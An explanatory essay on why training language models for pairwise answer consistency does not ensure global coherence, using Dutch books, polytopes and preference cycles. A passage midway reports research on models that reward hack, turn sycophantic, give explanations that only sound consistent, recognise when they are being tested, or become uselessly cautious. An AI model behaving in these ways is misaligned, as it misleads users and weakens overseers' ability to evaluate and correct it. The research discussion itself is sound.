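# Why pairwise consistency training does not guarantee global coherence

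## What coherence requires and what consistency training enforces

Consistency training is a family of methods for making a language model's answers to related questions agree. Suppose a model gives the Democratic Party a 60% chance of winning a US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, gives the Republican Party a 60% chance of winning the same election. Either forecast could be sensible alone, but at most one party can win, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives this example and uses such conflicts to grade forecasts about events that haven't happened yet.

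Training can remove such conflicts two or three answers at a time, but this doesn't guarantee that all of the model's answers fit together. Explaining why requires some definitions.

### Credences, coherence and Dutch books

A credence is the probability that a person or model assigns to a statement. Credences are coherent if a single probability distribution yields them all. In the election example, the winner is a Democrat, a Republican, or somebody else. The probabilities of these outcomes must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the two major parties cannot both get 0.6. They can both get 0.4, because the remaining 0.2 can go to the third outcome. If only the major parties could win, 0.4 and 0.4 would be incoherent too. Coherence therefore depends on the logical relations between the statements as well as on the numbers.

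Bets can also expose this fault. An agent with credence 0.6 in a statement regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's credences, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. A bettor can make a Dutch book against the model above by selling it one ticket on each party, which brings in $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

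In *La prévision* (1937), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for finitely many events, credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. The proof that coherence rules out a Dutch book is short. If one distribution yields all the credences, every bet priced at those credences has an expected value of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of the bets. A combination with an expected value of zero cannot make money in every outcome.

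The other half is geometric. Each outcome corresponds to a list of ones and zeros recording which statements are true in it. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of these lists, and they fill a convex region. A flat surface separates any point outside the region from the region, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book. In the election example, the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are the corners of a triangle, and the point (0.6, 0.6) lies a little beyond its longest edge.

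Philosophers dispute what this proves about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the loss is certain only if the bets take place. An agent can decline them, and a bettor who took the opposite side of each bet would give an incoherent agent a sure gain. This dispute matters little for language models, because the bets are imaginary and are used to measure incoherence.

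### The guaranteed profit

The instrument gives a number as well as a verdict. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define it as the most a bettor can be sure of winning per unit of total stake. Let $p_i$ be the model's credence in statement $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true in outcome $j$ and 0 if it is false. Let $b_i$ be the bettor's stake on statement $i$, negative for a bet against it. The bet costs $b_i p_i$ and returns $b_i$ if the statement is true. The guaranteed profit is then

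$$G(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's net payoff in outcome $j$. The minimum over outcomes is the bettor's worst-case payoff, and the maximum is the best worst case that any allowed choice of stakes can achieve. Without the cap on total stake, any guaranteed profit could be made arbitrarily large by scaling up the bets. This is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can solve it efficiently relative to the number of statements and outcomes.

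For the two parties at 60%, the best stakes are $-\tfrac12$ on each. If the Democrats win, the bettor's payoff is

$$-\tfrac12(1-0.6)-\tfrac12(0-0.6)=-0.2+0.3=0.1.$$

A Republican win gives the same 0.1 and an outsider win gives 0.6, so the worst case is 0.1. Shifting stake from one party to the other does not help, because it lowers the payoff if the more heavily staked party wins. The guaranteed profit is therefore ten cents per dollar staked.

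Andrews and Sarkar use a standard duality argument to show that the guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change to any single credence. In the example, lowering the credence for each party from 60% to 50% restores coherence, a change of 0.1 in each. The profit is therefore zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

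*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) traces this idea to 2003 work by Schervish and colleagues and to a theorem that De Bona and Finger proved in 2015 for the case where each stake is capped separately. Under that cap, the profit equals the sum of the corrections, which is 0.2 in the unweighted election example. The choice of cap changes the scale of the profit but not which probability assignments count as coherent.

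A guaranteed profit of zero does not mean that forecasts are accurate. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but will be wrong. Adding statements can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a profit of zero on ten statements may become positive when an eleventh is added.

Similarly, preferences are coherent if a single ranking or utility function yields them all. The counterpart of the Dutch book is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with C, it pays a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then holds C again and is three cents poorer. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) discusses de Finetti's theorem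 alongside one that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967 about purchases on a budget. Afriat showed that such purchases fit a utility function exactly when they contain no cycle of chosen bundles in which the buyer could have afforded the next bundle when choosing each one, and in at least one case the next bundle would have cost less than the one chosen.

### How consistency training works

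Consistency training penalises a model when its answers to related questions violate a stated relation. This requires sets of related questions, which Paleka and colleagues built without needing to know the right answers. They took base questions from prediction markets and news articles, and had a language model write others. The language model then turned a question P into its negation, or combined P and Q into "both P and Q" and "at least one of P and Q". A further model call removed sets whose questions did not have the intended relation.

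The model then answers the questions, normally one at a time so that it cannot adjust one answer to another. A program measures how far the answers depart from the relation. The table lists the usual relations, where $c$ is the model's credence, and a larger one that Paleka and colleagues also check.

| Relation | What the credences must satisfy | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $c(P)+c(\text{not }P)=1$ | 2 |
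| Paraphrase | $c(P)=c(Q)$ if P and Q mean the same | 2 |
| Implication | $c(P)\le c(Q)$ if P implies Q | 2 |
| Conjunction | $c(P\text{ and }Q)$ is at most the smaller of $c(P)$ and $c(Q)$, and at least $c(P)+c(Q)-1$ | 3 |
| Conjunction with disjunction | $c(P)+c(Q)=c(P\text{ and }Q)+c(P\text{ or }Q)$ | 4 |

For example, if the credences in P and Q are 0.7 and 0.8, the conjunction rule allows any credence from 0.5 to 0.7 in "P and Q". All ten checks in the paper, including several on conditional probabilities, compare two to four answers. Each is a local constraint, meaning a condition on a small fixed number of answers. "Pairwise" is a loose name for training on such checks, since some involve more than two answers.

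Paleka and colleagues built this pipeline to evaluate forecasters. Training adds a last step, which changes the model's weights. The general recipe in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) uses a consistency function $\phi$ that scores a group of questions and answers, for instance 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they conflict. The developer then maximises

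$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the ordinary training objective, $x$ for the questions and $y$ for the model's answers. The number $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. Reinforcement learning can do this directly by using $\phi$ as the reward. A simpler method samples many answers, discards the groups that conflict, and fine-tunes the model on what remains.

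Nothing in $\phi$ determines which answer should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its stated rules predict its behaviour. If a model's stated rule calls for refusing a request but the model complies, it can become consistent by refusing or by relaxing the rule. Likewise, election forecasts of 50% and 50%, 90% and 10%, or zero for both parties would all satisfy the constraint.

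### The case for it, and the objections

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Pres and colleagues argue that standard training scores each answer by itself, but some faults do not show up in any single answer. Their main example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Each reply may look reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares the replies to two users who hold different opinions and ask the same question. Similarly, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should also reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, but training on the first fact alone does not ensure this.

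A practical argument for consistency training is that developers have nearly run out of easily obtained text, and consistency checks can often produce a training signal from the model's own answers without outside labels. Pres and colleagues want developers to target specific inconsistencies that have persisted despite increases in scale, rather than aim for perfect consistency.

One objection is that the method only moves the difficulty, since someone must still specify the relations and collect the questions. Proponents reply that judging whether two answers conflict is much easier than writing the right answer, and that current models can do the judging. This is plausible for negations and paraphrases, but less clearly true of relations that involve many statements.

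A more damaging worry is that a model may satisfy the checks without being useful, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never says anything that could contradict anything else. Pres and colleagues accept this, and recommend combining the consistency term with ordinary helpfulness training or limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. They do not settle how often consistency pressure will make a model rigid where it should respond to context. They also address the objection that general methods and more data have usually overtaken hand-built structure, replying that their constraints apply to the model's behaviour and do not change its architecture.

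The paper's appendix discusses two safety risks. If human ratings define consistency, a model may learn to produce explanations that merely sound consistent. Strong pressure to behave the same way everywhere might also encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested. Pres and colleagues reply that consistent models will, on balance, be easier to oversee because deception will be harder to keep up, but this depends heavily on the constraints covering a rich enough set of situations.

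Some evidence supports the worry about what consistency reinforces. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 open models fine-tuned to misbehave in controlled ways. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but it tended to increase sycophancy, which improved in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. They argue that consistency pressure weakens unstable bad behaviour and strengthens bad behaviour that is already stable. However, fine-tuning on the models' own outputs accounted for much of the improvement, even without selection for consistency. The result shows that agreement can settle on the wrong answer, but it does not transfer directly to training on credences because none of the seven methods enforces the rules of probability.

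### From small groups to the whole

Pres and colleagues define $\phi$ for any number of answers, but their formulas for sycophancy, paraphrase and factual consistency each compare only two. They write that optimising self-consistency can "enforce globally coherent model behavior", but a model that passes every two-answer check after training may still not be globally coherent.

Andrews treats de Finetti's theorem as a way to decide which conditions to impose. The theorem guarantees that a single probability distribution yields every answer in a set if a bettor who can combine bets on all of them cannot guarantee a profit. A negation check allows bets on only two answers, so passing it does not provide that guarantee for the whole set.

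Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, makes the comparison exact by limiting the bettor to $k$ statements at a time. A bettor who can choose any $k$ statements has no guaranteed profit exactly when every group of at most $k$ answers is coherent on its own, a condition called $k$-local consistency. Raising $k$ never lowers the guaranteed profit. When $k$ equals the number of statements, the bettor can bet on all of them at once, and the condition becomes global coherence, which requires all the answers to be coherent together.

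Global coherence implies coherence in every group, because a distribution that yields all the answers also yields any selection of them. The question is whether coherence in every small group implies global coherence. In the election example, two answers conflict with each other, so checking that pair finds the conflict. If every conflict were like that, training on small groups would be enough. But if some conflicts appear only in larger groups, a model could pass every check in its training and still lose money to a bettor who combines more of its answers. Searching directly for such a bettor is, in general, computationally hard.

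## Three beliefs that fit in pairs but not together

Three answers can conflict even though no two of them do. Suppose three senators are due to vote on a bill, and let A, B and C be the claims that the first, second and third will vote for it. A model gives each claim a 50% chance of being true. When asked about two senators at a time, it gives an 80% chance that exactly one of A and B is true, and the same chance for B and C and for A and C.

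Each pair of beliefs is consistent on its own. The joint distribution below gives the model's credences in A, in B, and in the statement that A and B have different truth values.

| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A false | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Two of the 80% credences are also consistent with each other. Suppose that senator B votes by tossing a fair coin, and that A and C each independently vote the opposite way from B with probability 0.8. Every senator then has a 50% chance of voting yes, A and B differ 80% of the time, and so do B and C. This distribution matches five of the model's six credences. By symmetry, a similar distribution exists whichever 80% credence is left out, so any two of the six credences are coherent.

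The sixth answer does not fit this distribution, in which A and C differ only when exactly one of them opposes B. That happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Dropping the independence assumption can raise this figure, but not enough. If A and C each oppose B 80% of the time, then both oppose B at least 60% of the time, and whenever both do, they agree with each other. They can therefore differ at most 40% of the time, which is half the rate in the model's answer.

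A bettor can exploit this by selling the model, for each pair of senators, an 80-cent ticket that pays $1 if they vote differently. With three senators and only two ways to vote, at least two must vote the same way, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. The model therefore pays $2.40 for tickets that return at most $2, and loses at least 40 cents. The bettor's guaranteed profit is 0.4/3, or about 13 cents per dollar staked. This equals the distance from 80% to two thirds, the nearest coherent credence for each pair. Credences of two thirds are coherent because they follow from treating the six non-unanimous ways of voting as equally likely.

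Whether A and B differ puts no logical limit on whether B and C differ, so any credences in these two statements would pass a pairwise check, leaving training nothing to correct. The logical constraint involves all three statements, since the third is true exactly when one of the other two is true and the other false.

*Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky, 2020) derives the general rule behind the sum in this Dutch book. If $m$ statements cannot all be true, at least one is false in every outcome, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. Their probabilities of being true therefore add up to at most $m-1$. More generally, if at most $K$ of the statements can be true together, their credences can add up to at most $K$. Abramsky and Lucien Hardy showed in 2012 that, for tables of measurement results, every linear condition that coherence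 imposes is equivalent to a bound of this kind, if a statement may be listed more than once.

### From Boole to Bell

The English logician George Boole posed the general problem in 1862. He asked which relative frequencies of logically connected events could have come from actual observation, and called the answers "conditions of possible experience" (*Methodological Realism and Quantum Mechanics*, 2025). He also worked through an example with three two-valued variables (*From Boole to Leggett-Garg*, 2016).

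*The logic of non-simultaneously decidable propositions* (Specker, 1960) illustrates the three-variable conflict with a story. A seer in ancient Assyria doesn't want his daughter to marry, so he requires each suitor to predict which of three boxes contain a gem. Every prediction has at least two boxes both full or both empty, and the seer tells the suitor to open two such boxes. One always turns out to be full and the other empty. Nobody can open the third box afterwards, so nobody ever sees the impossible result of all three boxes differing from one another.

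Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010), in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*, proved that no joint distribution over the contents of the boxes yields these results. If the contents are fixed in advance, two boxes picked at random differ with probability at most 2/3, and a suitor who guesses at random should win one time in four. The senators are a milder case, with 80% in place of certainty. Specker himself was interested in the logic. If the first box is full, the second is empty; if the second is empty, the third is full; yet if the first is full, the third is empty. Each implication holds in every test a suitor can carry out, but the first two cannot be combined to conclude that the third box is full whenever the first is.

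Bell's theorem of 1964 provides a real counterpart in physics. In Abramsky's version, one experimenter, Alice, measures either $a$ or $a'$, and another, Bob, measures either $b$ or $b'$. Every result is 0 or 1. For a suitable pair of particles, quantum mechanics predicts that $a$ and $b$ always agree, that $a$ and $b'$ agree three quarters of the time, as do $a'$ and $b$, and that $a'$ and $b'$ *differ* three quarters of the time. These four relations cannot all hold at once, because the first three make $a'$ equal to $b'$. Their probabilities should therefore add up to at most 3, but they add up to 3.25.

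Each of the four pairs has an ordinary probability distribution, and any two distributions that share a quantity give it the same probabilities. Experiments have confirmed predictions of this sort. Nobody can make money from them, because each run measures only one of Alice's quantities and one of Bob's, and bets on the other pairs are never settled. Abramsky concludes that such data challenge the idea that all the quantities have definite values, but not logic or probability theory. The three senators are different because all of them vote and every bet is settled, so a model that gives these credences about ordinary facts is incoherent.

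### Longer cycles

The conflict can involve any odd number of claims. Arrange $n$ claims in a ring and ask, for each neighbouring pair, how likely the two are to differ. The truth values would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible when $n$ is odd, so at most $n-1$ of the $n$ pairs can differ. As Liang and his co-authors point out, the average credence can then be at most $(n-1)/n$. If the model gives every pair the same credence $q$ above that limit, the guaranteed profit is

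$$G=q-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The next table applies this formula to a model that gives each neighbouring pair a 95% chance of differing.

| Claims in the ring | Highest coherent average | Guaranteed profit at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 0.283 |
| 5 | 80.0% | 0.150 |
| 9 | 88.9% | 0.061 |
| 19 | 94.7% | 0.003 |
| 21 | 95.2% | 0 |

Only the complete ring of bets makes this profit. Removing one pair leaves a chain, and any credences about the differences along a chain are coherent, because one can start with the claim at one end and decide at each link, with the stated probability, whether the next claim differs. With 19 claims, any 18 of the difference statements are coherent, but all 19 together are not. Liang and colleagues also give a quantum system with a ring of five measurements in which neighbouring results differ with probability 0.894, above the limit of 0.8.

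Rings with an even number of claims can fail too, as Bell's example does with four. The truth value must change an even number of times on any trip round a ring, because it ends where it started, so credences that favour an odd number of changes strongly enough are incoherent. This rule gives exponentially many conditions, called cycle inequalities. *Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference* (2012) describes a method that nevertheless finds the most badly violated one in polynomial time, by turning the search into a shortest-path problem. A program that looks for cycles can therefore easily find a long one that checks of a fixed size all miss.

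Some conflicts contain no faulty cycle. For example, a model might give each of the ten pairs among five senators a 2/3 chance of voting differently. The credences for any four senators are coherent: if two of the four, chosen at random, vote yes and the others vote no, each pair differs with probability 2/3. A ring through all five also passes, since 2/3 is below its limit of 4/5. But at most six of the ten pairs can differ, when the senators split three to two, so coherent credences can average at most 3/5. The guaranteed profit is 2/3 − 3/5 = 1/15.

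### Ten events at one ninth each

The conflicts so far come from relations of agreement and difference, but much simpler statements can behave in the same way. Suppose that ten candidates compete for one post and a model gives each a credence of 1/9. Any nine of these credences are coherent, since they add up to exactly 1 and leave the tenth candidate with no chance. All ten add up to 10/9. A bettor who sells the model a one-dollar ticket on every candidate collects about $1.11 and pays out at most $1. The profit of 1/9 is spread over ten stakes, so

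$$G=\frac{10/9-1}{10}=\frac{1}{90}.$$

Again this is the distance to the nearest coherent credences, which are 1/10 each.

If a model gives each of $m$ candidates a credence of $1/(m-1)$, any $m-1$ of those credences are coherent, and the guaranteed profit is $1/(m(m-1))$. The profit is 1/6 for three candidates at 1/2 each, but only 1/9900 for a hundred candidates at 1/99 each. That is about a hundredth of a percentage point, so a model that rounds to whole percentages makes larger errors on most forecasts.

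If every group of $m-1$ answers is coherent, a Dutch book on all $m$ with a total stake of one dollar can guarantee a profit of at most $1/m$, whatever the statements are about. This limit shrinks as $m$ grows. To see why it holds, drop the bet with the smallest stake. That stake is at most $1/m$, and no bet can gain or lose more than its stake, so dropping it lowers the guaranteed profit by at most $1/m$. The remaining answers are coherent and allow no guaranteed profit, so the original profit was at most $1/m$. The profit can reach this limit exactly in an odd ring where the model assigns probability 1 to every neighbouring pair being different.

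A conflict that appears only in a large group of credences is therefore always small per unit of stake. It matters little if people use each credence by itself, since a small correction to each would remove the conflict. It matters more to someone who adds the credences up, because the ten candidates' probabilities still total 111%. The conflict is also hard to train away, because any check on noisy answers must tolerate small errors and so may miss it.

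### Local and marginal polytopes

The first section described the coherent credences as a convex region whose corners are the possible outcomes. When the credences concern single claims and pairs of claims, this region is called the marginal polytope (a polytope is a region with flat sides). In *MAP estimation via agreement on trees*, Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky compare it with a larger region, which later work calls the local polytope. A point belongs to the local polytope if every pair has a proper table of probabilities, like the one for A and B above, and all the tables that mention a claim give it the same credence. The number of these conditions grows no faster than the square of the number of claims, but the number needed to define the marginal polytope grows much faster when the pairs form cycles.

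If the single credences for the three senators stay at 50%, the three difference credences can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a cube. Every point in the cube passes the pair conditions, but the coherent points form a tetrahedron that fills only one third of it. The other two thirds are incoherent. The tetrahedron's corners are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the only patterns of difference that three votes can produce. The model's answers lie at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and Specker's boxes at (1, 1, 1), both outside the tetrahedron.

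Checking larger groups cuts the local region down. The levels have the name Sherali–Adams, after two researchers who introduced them in 1990. At level $k$, every group of $k$ claims must have a joint distribution, and the distributions must agree wherever groups overlap. *Convergence Rates of Smooth Message Passing with Rounding in Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2019) writes them as a nested sequence for $n$ claims,

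$$\mathbb{L}_2\supseteq\mathbb{L}_3\supseteq\dots\supseteq\mathbb{L}_n=\mathcal{M},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the marginal polytope. These levels count claims rather than answers and require overlapping groups to agree, so they do not match $k$-local consistency exactly, but they tighten in the same way. The three senators fail at level 3. The five senators pass level 4 and fail at level 5, and the ten candidates pass every level until the last.

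Checking larger groups of claims soon takes a lot of computation. A hundred claims contain 161,700 groups of three, but about 17 trillion groups of ten. There is probably no general shortcut either. Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics, proved that deciding whether credences for claims and their pairwise conjunctions are coherent is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and that a proposed proof of coherence is quick to check.

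### A bound from Helly's theorem

A possible world is a complete outcome that settles every statement. A Dutch book is minimal if no smaller set of its statements allows a guaranteed profit. With $N$ possible worlds, a minimal Dutch book has at most $N$ statements, so no larger group is needed to expose incoherence.

The proof uses Helly's theorem. In a space of $d$ dimensions, if every $d+1$ members of a finite collection of convex sets have a point in common, then all the sets do. A probability distribution over $N$ worlds consists of $N$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so the set of all such distributions has $N-1$ dimensions. It is a line segment for two worlds, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. The distributions that yield a given credence form a flat, convex slice of this set. The model's credences are coherent exactly when all the slices share a point. By Helly's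 theorem, they do if every $N$ of them share one, so any incoherent set of credences contains an incoherent group of at most $N$.

The bound is useful when there are many questions about few outcomes. A roll of one die has six possible worlds and 64 possible events, from "the number is even" to "the number is 2 or 5". If a model's credences in any number of these events conflict, then some group of at most six of them conflicts. The bound can also be exact. If one of the ten candidates must get the post, there are ten worlds, and the smallest conflicting group contains ten answers.

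The bound is useless for questions about many separate facts. Twenty logically independent claims have $2^{20}$ possible worlds, more than a million. A guarantee that some conflict involves at most that many answers adds nothing if the model has answered only two hundred questions. The number of worlds usually grows far faster than the number of questions, and useful guarantees must come from how the questions overlap.

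### When pairs are enough

Suppose that several groups of claims each have a joint distribution, and that the distributions agree on any claims the groups share. In 1962, the Soviet mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev identified the patterns of overlap for which a single distribution always fits all the groups, as Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) explain in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*. These are exactly the patterns without cycles, in a sense that also covers groups of more than two claims. Four database researchers found the same condition in 1983, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's work, while studying when tables that agree pairwise must all come from one large table.

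The safe direction works by gluing. If A and B have a joint distribution, B and C have another, and both give B the same credence, then

$$P(a,b,c)=\frac{P(a,b)\,P(b,c)}{P(b)}$$

is a joint distribution for all three that preserves both originals. (Combinations in which $P(b)$ is zero get probability zero.) This is the senators' coin toss from the start of the section. For longer lists, *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) sketches the same procedure one group at a time. It requires an order in which the claims that a new group shares with all earlier groups lie together inside one of those earlier groups. The resulting arrangement is a junction tree, which statisticians use to calculate probabilities in large models.

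*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) tests for cycles using Graham reduction, a procedure that repeatedly deletes any claim that belongs to only one group and any group that lies inside another. The pattern has no cycles if nothing is left at the end. The chain {A, B}, {B, C} disappears, but the triangle {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C} stays intact because each claim belongs to two groups and no group lies inside another.

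Proving the unsafe direction requires a conflict for every pattern with a cycle. Atserias and Kolaitis adapt a construction that Grigori Tseitin used in 1968 to build sets of logical formulas that cannot all be true together, although any fixed number of them can. It generalises the parity argument about rings from counting in twos to counting in larger steps. The hardest patterns are those in which every group except the whole set has a distribution, and *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) notes that constructing conflicts for them was pivotal in Vorob'ev's proof. The five senators are a conflict of this kind. When a pattern has a cycle, agreement within the groups does not guarantee coherence, but a model's answers may still be coherent, as they are for three senators with a 60% chance of differing in each pair.

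This gives consistency training a limited guarantee. If each base question appears in only one check and the base questions have no other logical relations, passing every check makes the whole training set coherent. The guarantee can fail when checks reuse questions in a loop. It also doesn't cover questions outside the set or systems in which several models supply different answers, a case that *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) studies.

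Extra questions can sometimes reduce a conflict among many claims to one among a few. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) gives Vorob'ev's theorem for chordal graphs, in which every cycle of four or more claims has a link cutting across it. In a ring of nine claims, a developer can also ask how likely the first claim is to differ from each of the six that are not next to it. These links divide the ring into seven triangles. If all seven are coherent, they can be glued into a distribution for the whole ring. So if the ring conflicts, at least one triangle must conflict too, whatever credences the model gives for the new links. Checking three answers at a time is then enough, provided the developer asks the right extra questions. When the questions overlap more densely, the groups that must be checked together become larger. For five senators with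 a question about every pair, only a check on all five together is enough.

### Conditional credences

Forecasts are often conditional, such as the chance of a recession if interest rates rise. The direction of the conditions then also matters. In *Coherence graphs*, Miranda and Zaffalon (2007) represent each assessment as a dot, with arrows to it from the variables it is conditional on and arrows from it to the variables it is about. They assume that each assessment is coherent by itself and ask when the whole collection must be coherent, regardless of the numbers.

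To guarantee that the assessments are coherent together, the graph must have no directed cycle, and no variable may receive arrows from more than one assessment. A chain of three forecasts meets both conditions: the chance of a rate rise, the chance of a recession given a rise or no rise, and the chance that the government loses the next election given a recession or no recession. Any probabilities in this chain are coherent together, because each step adds a new variable to the distribution built so far. If the model also forecasts the election directly, the election variable receives arrows from two assessments, and all four forecasts need checking together.

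Conditional probabilities that form a directed cycle can also be incoherent. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a passer-by is carrying an umbrella if it is raining, and 10% if it is not. It also gives a 50% chance of rain whether or not the passer-by has an umbrella. No joint distribution fits all these answers, because the first two make rain and umbrellas closely related while the others make them independent.

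When the graph fails the test, Miranda and Zaffalon use it to find which assessments need to be checked together. For each variable that has several incoming assessments or is in a cycle, they collect all the assessments that lead to it, then merge collections that share a variable. If each merged block is coherent, the whole set of assessments is coherent. In their example with eleven assessments, seven belong to one block and the other four need no joint check. The method also covers assessments that give a range of acceptable prices instead of one probability.

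Conditional credences can conflict even when a single joint distribution fits all of them, because a distribution does not constrain credences conditional on an event to which it gives probability zero. Miranda and Zaffalon therefore also use a stricter definition of coherence, and prove that the same graphs guarantee it. Their blocks are the smallest possible under the weaker definition. Smaller blocks are sometimes enough under the stricter one, but Miranda and Zaffalon leave open how to find the smallest.

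## Preference cycles longer than the comparisons checked

Preferences are easier to check than credences in one respect. If an agent has compared every pair of options and has no ties, any cycle in its preferences implies a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. In the five senators example, by contrast, the conflict appears only when all five are checked together.

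Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If it also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if it prefers A to C instead, then A, C and D form one. In any longer cycle, comparing the first option with the third either completes a cycle of three or leaves a cycle that skips the second option and is therefore one option shorter. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

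Counting each option's wins is enough to find out how many triples are cyclic. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, and an option with $w$ wins does this in $w(w-1)/2$ triples. With $n$ options, the number of cyclic triples is therefore

$$\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

This is equivalent to a formula of Kendall and Smith, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) quotes for the same purpose. If the agent in the example prefers A to C and B to D, then A, B, C and D have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, and the formula gives 4 − 2 = 2 cyclic triples: (A, B, D) and (A, C, D).

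Checking triples for cycles of strict preferences can miss a longer cycle when the agent is indifferent between some options. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, but is indifferent between A and C and between B and D. The four options form a cycle of strict preferences, but no three of them do. To rule out such cases, the check must also reject an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C.

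### When some comparisons are missing

The proof requires an answer for the diagonal. If nobody asks the agent to compare A with C or B with D, each triple contains only two comparisons, which cannot form a cycle. Any three of the four answers also fit a ranking, so the agent passes every check on three answers even though no ranking fits all four. For example, the ranking A, B, C, D fits every answer except the preference for D over A.

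The agent is still vulnerable to a money pump. If it pays one cent per swap, trading from D to C, B, A and back to D costs it four cents, and a trader can repeat the cycle for as long as the agent accepts the trades. At the same fee, a cycle of $n$ options costs the agent $n$ cents, so the trader's profit stays at one cent per trade however long the cycle is. By contrast, a Dutch book against $m$ answers that are inconsistent only when taken all together guarantees a profit of at most $1/m$ per unit of stake.

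It is normal for some pairs to go uncompared, because 500 options have 124,750 pairs. As with rings of claims, checking triples is still enough to rule out longer cycles if every loop of four or more options includes two that are compared directly but are not adjacent in the loop. A ring of $n$ options needs $n-3$ extra comparisons to meet this condition.

### Choices from budgets

Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every other bundle the shopper could have afforded at those prices. The shopper never compares most bundles directly, so many of the comparisons that would split a long preference cycle into shorter ones are missing.

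Three conditions rule out cycles in these revealed preferences. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, applies to pairs of choices. It forbids one choice from revealing a preference for bundle A over bundle B while the other reveals a preference for B over A. A shopper violates WARP by buying tea when coffee would have been cheaper, and later buying coffee when tea would have been cheaper. The strong axiom (SARP), which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, forbids cycles of any length among different bundles. Afriat proved that the generalized axiom (GARP) is equivalent to having a utility function. GARP also covers cycles of any length but allows for indifference, so it forbids a cycle only if at least one preference in it is strict.

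In the 1950s several economists believed that WARP was enough to guarantee a utility function. Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that it does imply SARP when there are only two goods. In 1960 David Gale gave a counterexample with three. At prices $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, Gale's shopper spends the whole budget on the three goods in the proportions

$$(4p_2-3p_1):(4p_3-3p_2):(4p_1-3p_3),$$

with a separate rule for prices that make one of these negative. This behaviour never violates WARP, but it does violate SARP. The table applies the rule to six sets of prices, each with a budget of 101.

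| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Other bundle in the table within budget | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 41, 40 | (2, 1, 0) | 101 | (2, 0, 1) | 100 |
| 34, 44, 33 | (2, 0, 1) | 101 | (1, 0, 2) | 100 |
| 41, 40, 30 | (1, 0, 2) | 101 | (0, 1, 2) | 100 |
| 44, 33, 34 | (0, 1, 2) | 101 | (0, 2, 1) | 100 |
| 40, 30, 41 | (0, 2, 1) | 101 | (1, 2, 0) | 100 |
| 33, 34, 44 | (1, 2, 0) | 101 | (2, 1, 0) | 100 |

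Each purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over the one in the next row, and the last purchase reveals a preference over the bundle in the first row. In each row, the other four bundles cost at least 110, so the table reveals only these six preferences. A utility function can fit any five of the purchases but not all six. In each row, a trader who sells the shopper the chosen bundle and buys the next row's cheaper bundle at the same prices makes one unit, or about 1% of what the shopper spends.

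Gale built a different chain from four price vectors and the symmetry between the goods, and described finding it as "considerable labour". *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (2022) finds a gap in Gale's main argument that no ranking could explain the shopper's choices, but shows that the chain alone proves this conclusion.

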